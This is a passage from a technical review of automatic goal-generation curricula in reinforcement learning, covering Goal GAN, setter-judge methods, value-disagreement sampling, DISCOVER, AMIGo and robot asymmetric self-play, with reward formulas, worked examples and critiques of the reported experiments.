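- asymmetric self-play
- SAGG-RIAC, the region-splitting method of Baranes and Oudeyer

Goal GAN learned faster than all four baselines on both tasks. In open space its goals formed a growing ring around the starting point, and in the maze they moved along the corridor as the solver improved. Asymmetric self-play and SAGG-RIAC did better than the two uniform samplers. Florensa and colleagues say SAGG-RIAC fell behind because it kept returning to areas it had already split into many regions.

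The comparison with self-play understates Goal GAN's lead. The learning curves count only how many times each method has drawn new goals, so they leave out the self-play setter's own attempts. Including these attempts would at least halve self-play's efficiency. However, Sukhbaatar and colleagues did not design self-play to improve coverage.

Two variants of Goal GAN test whether difficulty matters. One trains the generator on every goal from the previous iteration, regardless of label. Noise still spreads the goals outwards, but at a pace unrelated to the solver's ability, and the solver learned more slowly. The other variant is an oracle that draws points uniformly from the reachable area, tests the solver on each, and keeps only those in the band. This takes orders of magnitude more attempts, so the oracle serves only as an upper bound on performance, and Goal GAN came close to it.

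That is surprising, because only about 20 per cent of the goals Goal GAN trained on were in the band, compared with all of the oracle's. The share stayed near 20 per cent as the solver improved. The solver apparently needs a steady supply of suitable goals but can still learn when many others are unsuitable.

Another test replaced the band with learning progress, the change in the solver's success rate on a goal after an update. The learning curves were very similar, although measuring progress took more attempts. SAGG-RIAC also uses learning progress to choose goals and did worse, so its weakness on these tasks probably comes from how it divides the space rather than from its use of learning progress. The experiments support matching goals to the solver's ability, but they give little reason to prefer the band over other ways of doing so.

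In a maze with several branching paths, the goals of intermediate difficulty lie in several places at once. Florensa and colleagues tested this case with a simple moving point instead of the Ant. The generator followed all the branches without being given their number. In one run, coverage rose from 0.014 at the first iteration to 0.53 at the tenth, 0.78 at the thirtieth and 0.98 at the hundredth.

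The last experiment confined the moving point to the thin strip described earlier, which takes up a shrinking share of the space as dimensions are added. Coverage after 200 iterations fell sharply with each added dimension for uniform sampling and for the variant that ignores labels, and fell less for Goal GAN. The oracle had perfect coverage, and so did uniform sampling with the distance penalty. The penalty worked here because the best policy in an open strip is to head straight for the goal, but it had left the Ant standing still.

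### A setter that can aim for any difficulty

Racanière and colleagues replace the band with an adjustable success probability. Their setter receives random noise z and a requested feasibility f between 0 and 1, and outputs a goal S(z, f) that the solver should reach with probability f. During training they draw f uniformly, so the solver practises at every level of difficulty. A fifth of the requests fall outside the range 0.1 to 0.9.

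A third network, the judge, learns from the solver's results to estimate J(g), the log-odds that the solver will reach goal g. Because the judge generalises from one goal to similar ones, it needs only one attempt per goal. Goal GAN needs several, because a single attempt gives a success rate of either 0 or 1, which is always outside the band.

The setter minimises the sum of three losses:

- **Validity:** the average of −log p(S⁻¹(g + ξ, f)) over goals g that the solver has achieved, whether or not it was trying to. The small noise ξ prevents overfitting. This loss makes the setter more likely to produce goals like those.
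- **Feasibility:** the average of (J(S(z, f)) − log(f/(1 − f)))². This penalises any gap between the requested difficulty and the judge's estimate.
- **Coverage:** the average of log p(S(z, f)). Minimising it spreads the setter's goals out.

Computing the validity loss requires working backwards from a goal to the noise that would have produced it, so the setter has to be an invertible network. The coverage loss has a slightly confusing name, because it concerns the variety of the setter's goals and not the solver's success rate.

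To illustrate the feasibility loss, suppose the setter is asked for a goal with f = 0.9, whose log-odds are about 2.2, and outputs one that the judge rates at even odds, whose log-odds are 0. The penalty is the squared difference, about 4.8. The setter is updated by gradient descent through the judge, whose weights stay fixed. Like Goal GAN's generator, the setter receives no reward for the solver's success or failure. When Racanière and colleagues requested feasibilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the solver's actual success rates were slightly higher than requested.

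How much each loss matters depends on the task. When the agent had to find pairs of colours, removing any one of the three losses made the solver substantially worse. When it had to find single colours, several combinations of fewer losses were enough. In a grid world where the agent merges coloured objects to make new ones, validity and coverage were necessary but feasibility only made the results more consistent, so controlling difficulty is apparently not always the most important part of a curriculum.

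The objects in the grid world change from one episode to the next, so the possible goals do too. Racanière and colleagues therefore showed the setter and judge an observation of the current world. Their solver performed almost as well as one that practised on goals drawn from the true distribution of possible tasks. But with more objects and colours, the setter couldn't reliably produce feasible goals.

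Racanière and colleagues also compared their method with Goal GAN. The two did about equally well when the goal was a location in a room, but Goal GAN did worse on the colour tasks, where it tended to choose goals that were too easy. They suggest that its discriminator mostly separated possible goals from impossible ones. This is weaker evidence against the original Goal GAN than it may appear, because they averaged only three runs per method and used their own adaptation, which trained the generator and solver at the same time instead of in turns.

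### Disagreement as a sign of difficulty

*Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) finds suitable goals by training several networks, usually three, to predict the return the solver will get on each goal. The networks start with different random weights and learn from different samples of the same experience. The method doesn't measure success rates or train a generator.

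For an easy goal, all the networks have seen many successes and predict a high return. For a hopeless goal, they have seen only failures and predict a low one. At the edge of the solver's ability, random exploratory actions sometimes produce a lucky success, and the networks' predictions differ. The method therefore draws a set of candidate goals uniformly, calculates the standard deviation δ(g) of the predictions for each, and selects goals with probability

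P(g) = δ(g) / Σ δ(g′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates.

Suppose the solver loses 1 point for every step before it reaches the goal, up to 50. The three networks predict −5, −5 and −6 for a nearby goal, −50, −49 and −50 for one behind a wall, and −20, −35 and −48 for one around the next corner. The standard deviations are about 0.5, 0.5 and 11.4, so the method selects the goal around the corner 92 per cent of the time.

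Zhang and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks with a simulated arm or hand, three mazes and the two Ant tasks from the Goal GAN paper. They combined it with the relabelling of Andrychowicz and colleagues. On most of the arm, hand and maze tasks, the solver needed fewer attempts to learn than with uniform goals or with three methods based on learning progress or related measures, although uniform goals were competitive on some. In the mazes, three networks worked as well as ten, and squaring δ(g) or otherwise reshaping it had little effect.

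The method also learned much faster than Goal GAN on the Ant tasks, even though the scoring rules favoured Goal GAN. Zhang and colleagues required their own solver to be at the goal on the final step, while Goal GAN's solver only had to reach it at any step. They also didn't count the steps Goal GAN used to label goals when they plotted its learning curve. This is puzzling, because Florensa and colleagues describe a way to label goals that needs no extra steps.

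But uniformly sampled goals with relabelling also beat Goal GAN. Zhang and colleagues' solvers reuse old experience, while Goal GAN's solver learns only from recent attempts, and this difference alone may explain much of the gap. The Ant results are therefore poor evidence that choosing goals by disagreement produces better goals than Goal GAN does.

Drawing candidate goals uniformly also brings back impossible goals, as in the six-dimensional strip. *Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2023) also selects goals by how much several value estimates disagree, but only from states the agent has visited.

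Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* by training the solver in the same way for every method they tested. Their own setter keeps 100 candidate goals, called particles, and moves them around the goal space. A learned predictor of success attracts the particles to goals of medium difficulty, a model of the states reached so far keeps them away from impossible goals, and a repulsive force stops them from bunching together.

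This method had the best coverage in four point mazes and in two arm tasks with added obstacles. It did about as well as its competitors in an Ant maze and a hard lifting task. Goal GAN was the least efficient baseline, which Castanet and colleagues attribute to unstable training and impossible goals. They also criticise the setter of Racanière and colleagues, which they did not test, because invertible networks have trouble representing goal spaces with sharp breaks such as walls.

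When Castanet and colleagues added walls partway through training, their solver returned to its earlier peak performance, while the solver trained with Goal GAN levelled off below its earlier peak. Once the predictor rates every goal as mastered, the repulsive force spreads the particles over the whole reachable area. Some particles land where the solver now fails, and those failures correct the predictor.

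### Goals that lead towards a target

Goals of intermediate difficulty suit a solver that has to reach every point. If people care about only one distant goal, many of these practice goals will lead in the wrong direction. Racanière and colleagues added a loss that draws the setter towards the goals people want. In the colour-pair task, the solver learned the target pairs much faster with this directed setter than with the undirected one.

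DISCOVER, the 2025 method of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, makes direction part of the choice. From the goals the agent has already achieved, it selects the one with the highest

α[V(s₀, g) + σ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + σ(g, g*)].

Here s₀ is the starting state, g* is the target, and V and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions of several value networks. V is roughly minus the number of steps from one point to the other. The first bracket is higher for goals that the agent can reach but is still unsure about, and the second is higher for goals that seem close to the target. If two goals are both 20 steps from the start, but one is 80 steps from the target and the other 120, DISCOVER chooses the closer one unless the uncertainty terms outweigh the difference.

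DISCOVER adjusts goal difficulty through α, raising it when the agent has been missing too many of its goals and lowering it when the agent has been reaching too many. A target success rate of about 50 per cent worked best. This requirement is looser than the band because it applies to the average over recent goals, so a mixture of very easy and very hard goals could satisfy it.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested DISCOVER in Ant mazes, in arm tasks and in point mazes of up to six dimensions. It learned to reach difficult targets significantly faster than the other ways of selecting goals. One of those used only DISCOVER's first bracket, which selects goals by achievability and uncertainty but ignores the target. In the point mazes, DISCOVER succeeded in six dimensions, while the undirected methods eventually succeeded in two but failed in more than three, even with 50 million steps.

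The likely reason is the amount of space to explore. A space ten cells long on each side has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. An undirected setter has to spread its goals over all of them, while a directed one can stay near a path to the target. On the arm, where the goal space is largely unconfined, always practising the target itself worked better than some of the undirected methods. However, DISCOVER relies on value estimates for places the agent has not yet reached to direct its goals, and training several value networks requires more computation.

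*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sends the agent to a goal at the edge of what it has explored. From there, the agent heads for the main goal, whereas DISCOVER's agent acts randomly. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is another curriculum for a single target. It scores a policy by the share of the episode spent at the goal instead of by success or failure, so a policy that arrives early and stays gets a higher score.

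### Recent ways of estimating what the solver can reach

Some current robot training uses a much simpler rule to adjust goal difficulty. *Prepare to Turn* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to run through a sequence of goals. The range of distances and turning angles widens when the robot reaches more than 80 per cent of recent goals and narrows when it reaches fewer than 20 per cent. Training starts with straight runs of 1.5 to 2 metres and can progress to turns in any direction. The rule needs no generator and no labels for individual goals, but its designers had to know in advance what makes a goal hard.

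*Self-Curriculum Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Shape Control of Deformable Linear Objects* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty without extra attempts in the environment. Two robot arms hold the ends of a cable and bend it into a requested shape. Before each round of training, the method takes 5,000 shapes the cable has already been in and uses a learned model of the cable to simulate five attempts at each. It keeps the shapes for which the closest distance to the goal, averaged over the five attempts, is between 20 and 30 millimetres, where within 20 millimetres counts as success. It then selects 20 shapes that differ from one another, favouring those where the model is uncertain.

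This band can include shapes that the solver narrowly misses every time, which Florensa and colleagues would reject as too hard. The solver would learn nothing from these shapes with a sparse reward, but Liang and colleagues also reward the arms for getting closer. When they removed the difficulty filter, training became unstable, and performance collapsed in the tasks where the cable started straight.

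The system completed all 30 tests on real cables and a rope without training on the real robots. A separate camera-guided controller took over once the error fell below 30 millimetres, so these tests do not cleanly measure the goal selection. A learned policy that had to complete the task on its own succeeded in only 9 of the 30.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) keeps the band from 0.1 to 0.9 but changes when difficulty is measured. The agent explores grid worlds without being told its goal and has several episodes to work out what earns a reward. Difficulty is the failure rate in the last of those episodes, after the agent has had time to adapt. Measuring this for every candidate would take too long, so another network predicts it.

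A separate goal-search policy collects the candidates, and its reward is the predicted difficulty of the states it visits. Unlike Goal GAN's generator, this part of the setter therefore receives more reward for goals the solver is likely to fail. The band limits this effect by excluding candidates that are too hard, unless no candidates fall within it.

In new grid worlds, the trained agent reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as an agent acting at random. It still received no reward on 60 per cent of the tasks in two of the three benchmarks. Pappalardo also collected candidate goals with a random policy. Restricting those goals to the intermediate-difficulty band helped, but the agents trained with the difficulty-seeking policy did best.

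## Paying the setter for slow successes

The time-difference reward is highest for the setter when the solver fails, while Goal GAN's generator receives no reward for the solver's results. *Learning with AMIGo: Adversarially Motivated Intrinsic Goals* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) takes a middle position, rewarding the setter only if the solver reaches the goal and takes a while to get there.

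They built it for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes. A program generates a new layout for every episode, so the agent can't memorise a route. The environment's own reward is sparse because, in the tasks they chose, the agent has to reach a ball, which usually means finding a key and opening a locked door.

The setter sees the whole grid at the start and names one tile. The solver reaches the goal when it changes whatever is on that tile, such as by stepping onto it, picking up a key there, opening a door, or dropping something. If the solver succeeds before the episode ends, the setter names another tile.

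### One goal, three stages of ability

Let t⁺ be the number of steps the solver takes to reach the goal, with t⁺ = 0 if it never does. The setter's reward is

R_A = +α if t⁺ ≥ t*, and −β if t⁺ < t*.

The threshold t* separates slow successes from fast ones. Because a failure counts as t⁺ = 0, the setter receives the same penalty for a failure as for a success that came too quickly. Campero and colleagues chose α = 0.7 and β = 0.3 by trying five values for each.

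The solver receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/t_max if it reaches the goal at step t, where t_max is the maximum episode length, and 0 if it misses the goal. Reaching the goal sooner therefore always increases its reward.

Suppose that t* is 20, t_max is 200, and the setter's first goal is a tile behind a closed door:

| Solver's ability | Steps taken | Setter's reward | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
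| Can't open doors yet | never arrives | −0.3 | 0 |
| Opens the door after some wandering | 40 | +0.7 | 0.82 |
| Goes straight there | 10 | −0.3 | 0.955 |

The same tile changes from a bad choice to a good one and back again. A tile inside a wall always scores −0.3, and this penalty is the only thing that discourages the setter from choosing impossible goals.

If the solver reaches a goal slowly with probability q, the setter's average reward for it is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3. The best goal is therefore one the solver always reaches, slowly, whereas Goal GAN tends to select goals with a success rate near one half. α and β don't change which goal is best when the setter is judged one goal at a time, because (α + β)q − β always rises with q. They do change how much this reward counts relative to the setter's other rewards.

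### Why the threshold has to move

In early experiments with a fixed threshold, the setter learned to propose harder goals, but Campero and colleagues had to choose the threshold carefully for each environment, depending on its size and complexity. In a small grid, a competent solver may never need 60 steps to reach anything, while in a large one, a threshold of 10 would reward the setter for proposing tiles in the next room.

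The threshold t* therefore rises by one whenever the solver produces ten slow successes in a row. If slow successes were independent and happened 90 per cent of the time, ten attempts would all be slow successes about 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent if the rate were 70 per cent. So the threshold rises quickly only when the setter has become very good at finding slow goals.

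Raising t* eventually stops the setter from being rewarded for distant tiles that the solver has already mastered. If the shortest route to a tile takes 30 steps and t* is 20, even a solver that takes the shortest route will exceed t*. The setter would continue to receive 0.7 for that tile after the solver had mastered it, until t* passed 30. AMIGo's setter doesn't travel to the tile itself, so it can't compare its own time with the solver's.

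### Two other payments

Both setter and solver also receive the environment's reward when the solver completes the real task, whatever tile the setter had named. Without this shared reward, the setter would have to direct a solver that had become good at the task to other tiles. The episode also ends as soon as the solver completes the task, so the setter would receive a penalty of 0.3 if the solver hadn't yet reached the named tile.

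The setter gets a second bonus if the contents of its chosen tile change when the next episode begins, for example if a door in one layout is a wall in the next. This steers it towards keys, doors and other things that vary between layouts. Campero and colleagues concede that the bonus might not be useful everywhere. They also add an entropy term when training both networks, which keeps the setter from settling on a few tiles.

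### Results on six MiniGrid tasks

The experiments used three sizes of KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key to a locked room, and three versions of ObstructedMaze, where boxes may hide the keys and balls may block the doors. Campero and colleagues ran each method five times on each task. They compared AMIGo with IMPALA, a standard algorithm with no exploration bonus, with asymmetric self-play, and with four kinds of bonus:

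- **Count** pays for rarely visited states.
- **RND** pays for states where a trained network can't yet predict the output of a fixed random one.
- **ICM** pays for actions whose results the agent predicted badly.
- **RIDE** pays for actions that greatly change the agent's internal representation of the state.

The table gives the average environment reward at the end of training, where 1 would be an instant success:

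| Task | AMIGo | RND | RIDE | Count | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ObstructedMaze-1Dl | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlhb | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.16 |
| KeyCorridorS4R3 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| KeyCorridorS5R3 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ObstructedMaze-1Q | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asymmetric self-play scored 0 on all six tasks. IMPALA scored 0 on the easier tasks and was assumed to fail on the harder ones, where it was not run.

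Only AMIGo earned any reward on the last two tasks, but on the first three it was no better than RND and RIDE. Its runs on the hard tasks mostly either worked or failed completely, so the low averages don't represent a typical run. On ObstructedMaze-1Q it learned the task in one run out of five, and its average of 0.54 on KeyCorridorS4R3, with a standard deviation of 0.45, is about what three good runs and two failures would give.

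The comparison with the bonus methods looks careful. Those methods often do better when the agent sees only its surroundings, so Campero and colleagues tried four combinations of full and partial views and reported the best. The comparison with asymmetric self-play is much weaker. They ran only the reverse game, although the choice between reverse and reset had made a large difference in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' maze. They also tried only 5, 10 and 20 for what appears to be the length of a self-play turn, which is short for tasks like these. They did check that the self-play code could learn in an empty room and in a smaller KeyCorridor.

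In a run on ObstructedMaze-1Q, the setter began with tiles near the agent, moved on to tiles that required crossing rooms and opening doors, and finally chose tiles with objects to move. Its reward dropped each time the solver caught up and then recovered as it found harder goals. It often began proposing goals with objects before the solver had earned any reward from the environment.

### What the ablations show

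The appendix reports how many steps each version of AMIGo needed to learn each task. The full version learned the two easiest tasks in 7 and 8 million steps and the other four in 140 to 370 million.

Without the environment's reward for the setter, AMIGo learned only the two easiest tasks, in 240 million and 50 million steps. Without the bonus for tiles that change between episodes, it again learned only those two, in 400 million and 37 million steps. So the threshold reward needed both additions to solve any of the harder tasks. The changing-tile bonus alone didn't solve even the medium tasks.

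Adding a bonus for new kinds of goal made little difference. The version with the bonus failed on ObstructedMaze-1Q, but the full version succeeded there in only one of five runs, so the failure is very weak evidence against the bonus.

Campero and colleagues also tried replacing the all-or-nothing threshold with two smoother rewards:

- **Gaussian:** −1 for a failure, and 1 − (t⁺ − t*)²/(2σ²) for a success, where σ sets the width of the peak.
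- **Linear-exponential:** t⁺/t* below the threshold, and e^(−(t⁺ − t*)/c) above it, where c sets how fast the reward falls.

The Gaussian version learned only the two easiest of the six tasks, and slowly. The linear-exponential version learned nothing on any of them. Campero and colleagues attribute this to the setter converging on goals that gave it less reward than the best ones and did not help with the task.

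That could follow from the reward formulas. With t* = 20, the linear-exponential setter receives 0.75 for a tile the solver reliably reaches in 15 steps, so it has little reason to risk anything harder. The threshold reward would give it −0.3 for the same tile. The linear-exponential reward is also 0 for a failure, so the setter isn't penalized for impossible goals. The Gaussian reward is lower for any success more than 2σ steps from t* than for a failure, and this includes the very slow successes that AMIGo is supposed to encourage.

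### The case for a setter that doesn't act

Campero and colleagues prefer AMIGo to Alice-Bob play because only one agent acts in the environment, the environment needn't be resettable or reversible, and the setter can choose a tile that no policy has reached yet. But the setter must be able to see the whole grid, and it needs a rule for checking whether a tile has changed.

A more serious objection is that people have to choose the two weights, the starting threshold, the run of ten and the size of each increase by hand. Campero and colleagues themselves call the schedule a heuristic. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows how poorly one setting transfers between environments. In MiniGrid, the threshold started at 7 and could rise to 100. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, it started at 1 and was capped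 at 2. With a threshold of 2, almost any success counts as slow, so the setter is in effect rewarded just for success.

### Later results on the same tasks

AMIGo's lead on the hardest tasks didn't last long. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, solved twelve MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps each, including five of AMIGo's six, and they did so without any setter. NovelD pays the agent for stepping from a familiar state into a less familiar one:

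bonus = max(novelty(next state) − α·novelty(current state), 0),

where α is now a scaling factor and RND supplies the novelty. The agent gets this bonus only on its first visit to the new state in an episode.

In that comparison, AMIGo solved only the smallest KeyCorridor. But the researchers stopped every method at 120 million steps, and AMIGo needed at least 140 million on each of the harder tasks, according to its own paper. The test shows that NovelD learns much faster, but AMIGo might have solved those tasks with more time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also object that AMIGo's goal rewards never fade, so the solver never works only on the real task. NovelD's bonus shrinks towards zero as the whole environment becomes familiar.

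Mu and colleagues ran both methods again and got a far more mixed picture. They also tested L-AMIGo, which keeps AMIGo's threshold reward but has the setter choose short descriptions, such as "pick up the key", instead of tiles. A second network learns which descriptions are achievable in the current layout. These are the average rewards after leaving out the best and worst quarter of the runs:

| Task | AMIGo | NovelD | L-AMIGo |
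|---|---|---|---|
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| KeyCorridorS4R3 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| KeyCorridorS5R3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| ObstructedMaze-1Dl | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlhb | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| ObstructedMaze-1Q | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

NovelD's score of zero on KeyCorridorS5R3 is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where it solved the task in about 40 million steps. One reason may be that Mu and colleagues set α to 1 in MiniGrid, while the original experiments had found that 0.5 worked best. AMIGo's scores also changed a lot, for example from 0.92 to 0.18 on ObstructedMaze-1Dl. Its solver now saw only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, and the training settings were different. I would not rank the two methods on this evidence.

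L-AMIGo's results are more informative, because the setter's reward is the same as AMIGo's. Changing what counts as a goal raised the score on ObstructedMaze-1Q from 0.17 to 0.88. Much of the gain remained when Mu and colleagues replaced each description with an arbitrary number, so the benefit comes mainly from grouping many states into one meaningful goal, and less from the wording. For these tasks, the choice of goal space seems to matter at least as much as the setter's reward formula.

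More recent work on MiniGrid has mostly improved exploration bonuses. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), rewards the agent for reaching states that are many steps from everything it has already seen in the episode. It came close to the best possible score on ObstructedMaze-Full within 20 million steps, about twice as efficiently as NovelD. ObstructedMaze-Full is harder than any of AMIGo's six tasks, and AMIGo needed 370 million steps for its one success on ObstructedMaze-1Q.

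Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, removed the task reward and counted how often agents completed KeyCorridorS4R3 and ObstructedMaze-2Dlhb by exploring alone. Their bonus favours steps on which several learned models of the environment disagree, after discounting what earlier steps in the same imagined sequence would already reveal. On KeyCorridorS4R3, it did about as well as APT, an older method that rewards the agent for spreading out over many different states. On ObstructedMaze-2Dlhb, APT completed the maze about twice as often.

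## Paying the setter for failures and teaching the solver from its demonstrations

OpenAI's robotics team wanted a single policy that could rearrange objects on a table into any layout a person might request. Earlier work had used asymmetric self-play to supplement training on a target task. Plappert and colleagues instead trained their solver only on goals from the setter, then tested it for zero-shot generalisation, which is success on tasks it had never practised.

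Plappert and colleagues also simplified the setter's reward, so that the setter earns points when the solver fails, however long either takes. Without the time term, nothing discourages the setter from choosing goals far beyond the solver's ability. The solver can still learn from these goals by copying the setter, which has just reached them with an identical arm.

Both ideas had appeared in the 2018 hierarchical method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who trained the solver to imitate the setter's actions on every goal but gave imitation a weight of only 0.03. Plappert and colleagues gave imitation a much larger role.

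### Five goals on a simulated table

The robot is a simulated UR16e industrial arm with a two-fingered gripper. At each step, a policy chooses how far to move the gripper in three directions, turn it about two axes, and open or close the fingers. The setter and solver are separate networks of the same design, both with memory, but only the solver receives a goal.

Each episode begins with objects in random positions on two identical copies of the table, and has up to five rounds:

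1. The setter acts for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with blocks. The final layout becomes the goal.
2. The program checks the goal. If no object has moved, or one has fallen off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
3. The solver tries to reproduce the layout on its own table, with a limit of 200 steps per object. It succeeds when every object is within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target.
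4. After a success, the next round begins. After a failure, the solver sits out the remaining rounds, which count as failures, while the setter continues to set goals.

Playing several rounds in an episode lets the setter build on its earlier goals, for example by turning a tower of two blocks into a tower of three. The solver can also use its memory of one round to adjust its actions in the next, because friction and other physical properties stay the same throughout an episode.

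Plappert and colleagues matched a policy with a past version of its opponent in 20 per cent of games to make training more stable and to keep the policies from forgetting earlier skills.

### What each policy earns

The rewards for one round are:

| Setter's goal | Solver's result | Setter's reward | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | no attempt | 0 | none |
| Valid | fails | 1 + 5 = 6 | per-object reward |
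| Valid | succeeds | 1 | 5 + per-object reward |
| Valid, but out of zone | fails | 1 − 3 + 5 = 3 | per-object reward |
| Valid, but out of zone | succeeds | 1 − 3 = −2 | 5 + per-object reward |

The zone is the space the gripper can reach and the camera can see. The solver gets a reward of 1 when an object reaches its target and loses 1 if the object later leaves it, so each object adds at most 1 per round.

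Suppose there are two blocks and the setter produces five valid goals, all in the zone. If the solver reaches all five, the setter earns 5 × 1 = 5 and the solver earns 5 × (5 + 2) = 35. If the solver fails the first goal, all five rounds count as failures, so the setter earns 5 × 6 = 30 and the solver earns at most 1, for a single block in the right place. If the solver first fails in round k, the setter earns 35 − 5k, so it earns more the earlier the solver fails.

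After that first failure, the setter earns 6 for any valid goal in the zone, whether it nudges a block by five centimetres or builds a tower. The setter observes only the arm and the objects on its own table, so it can't learn to wait for a failure and then set easy goals. But its rewards in those rounds give the learning algorithm no information about which goals are hard.

The zone penalty discourages out-of-zone goals but does not rule them out. The setter gets a reward of 3 for an out-of-zone goal that the solver always misses, the same as its average reward for an in-zone goal that the solver misses 40 per cent of the time. The setter could therefore still gain by leaving the zone when the solver is strong.

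Later work often simplifies this reward. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) sets the setter's reward to 1 if the solver finishes too far from the goal and 0 otherwise. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) credits the robotics work for the same idea and applies it to two language models, one that writes questions and one that answers them.

### How the solver copies the setter

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to give higher probability to the actions in recorded demonstrations. Here the demonstrations come from the setter, in four steps:

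1. The program records the states and actions of the setter's turn, from the first state s₀ to the last state s_T.
2. It adds s_T to every step as the goal. The setter had no goal input, but the recording now has the form of a policy pursuing s_T from the start.
3. It keeps the recording only if the solver failed. The setter may have reached s_T by accident and by a roundabout route, which a solver that can already get there shouldn't copy.
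4. It trains the solver on both reinforcement learning and cloning, minimising L = L_RL + 0.5·L_abc.

The relabelling resembles that of Andrychowicz and colleagues, except that the solver learns from another policy's actions instead of its own.

The usual cloning loss is the average of −log π_B(a | s, g), where π_B(a | s, g) is the probability that the solver takes the demonstrated action a in state s with goal g. Plappert and colleagues found that this sometimes changed the policy too abruptly. They therefore borrowed a limit from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for both policies:

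L_abc = −E[ clip( π_B(a | s, g; θ) / π_B(a | s, g; θ_old), 1 − ε, 1 + ε ) ], with ε = 0.2.

Here θ_old are the solver's parameters when it collected the data, and θ are the parameters now being trained. If the solver gave a demonstrated action a probability of 0.10 under θ_old, the loss raises that probability to 0.12 and then stops. The next batch can raise it by another 20 per cent. At that rate, the probability would take 13 batches in total to pass 0.9.

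As printed, the formula is also constant when the ratio is below 0.8, so the loss would stop raising the probability of a demonstrated action just when that probability had fallen most. Standard PPO avoids this by taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. The code probably does too, since the paper's explanation mentions only the upper limit.

The filter in step 3 also lets through demonstrations of goals the solver never attempted. In the paper's pseudocode, a single flag records whether the solver has succeeded, and after the first failure it stays false for the rest of the episode, so every later valid trajectory from the setter goes into the cloning data.

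Suppose the solver has a 20 per cent chance of failing any goal. The average episode then adds 0.67 demonstrations for goals the solver tried and missed, and 1.64 for goals it never tried. The solver would have reached 80 per cent of the untried goals, so more than half of the demonstrations would be for goals it didn't need help with. This hardly matters early in training, when the solver fails almost every goal.

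### Blocks, and curricula made by hand

The first experiments used one or two blocks and four test tasks:

- **Push:** move the blocks to given positions and orientations on the table.
- **Flip:** do the same with a different letter on each face, so that every face must point the right way.
- **Pick-and-place:** hold one block at a point in the air.
- **Stack:** put two blocks in a tower, in the right order and at the right place.

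With self-play, the solver learned all four tasks without training on any of them. Plappert and colleagues compared it with policies trained directly on a mixture of these tasks. One had no curriculum and learned nothing. The other three had hand-made curricula that became harder whenever performance passed a threshold.

The first curriculum started with goals close to the blocks' initial positions and loose rotation requirements, then made both more demanding. The policy learned only to push and flip a single block. The second gradually increased the share of pick-and-place and stacking goals, and the policy learned no skill at all. The third combined everything, and the policy still couldn't pick up or stack blocks. The researchers say they spent a good deal of time trying to improve these curricula, and that the tasks were easier with a smaller table and no rotation requirement, so the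 failures partly reflect the difficulty of the setup they chose.

The policies with hand-made curricula had no demonstrations to copy, and the ablations show how much that matters. This result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a learned setter produces a better curriculum than people do.

### Four ablations

Plappert and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, again with one or two blocks:

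| Part removed | Effect on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| Cloning | the solver fails all of them |
| Clipping of the cloning loss | slightly slower on pick-and-place and stacking, with some instability |
| Filter on demonstrations | noticeable instability on flipping |
| Multiple goals (one per episode instead of five) | much slower and less stable |

Without cloning, the solver did worse than the policy with the distance curriculum, which had at least learned to push and flip one block. So the failure reward did not produce a usable curriculum here on its own, but combining the setter's goals with its demonstrations succeeded.

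The ablations don't measure how much the setter's reward contributes. A setter that moved blocks at random would also supply goals with demonstrations, and a person could write a program to demonstrate each goal in a hand-made curriculum. Plappert and colleagues tested neither alternative. The reward probably matters for the harder skills, because a random setter would seldom lift a block, let alone stack two.

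The filter may have had little effect because it is loose. If the full method already copies many demonstrations for goals the solver could have reached, removing the filter only adds more of them. A stricter filter that kept only goals the solver had tried and failed to reach might have made more difference. No ablation removed the 20 per cent of games played against past opponents, so it is unclear whether they were necessary.

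### Harder goals and stranger objects

The setter found goals that the researchers hadn't included in their tests. It lifted several blocks at once, and it built a tower that it kept upright with part of the arm. A solver would be unlikely to discover such tricks alone, but it eventually learned them through cloning. On their project page, Plappert and colleagues also describe a solver that exploits friction to move objects and uses complicated arm movements to grasp and turn them.

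To test whether the setter and solver were really improving, Plappert and colleagues saved copies of each at different points in training and paired every setter with every solver. With two blocks, later setters produced goals on which a given solver succeeded less often, and later solvers succeeded more often against a given setter. This is evidence against a common problem in self-play, in which each policy adapts to its current opponent and loses the ability to handle older ones. They suggest that the process could lead to unbounded complexity, but their evidence is a trend within training on two blocks, where the number of interesting arrangements is limited.

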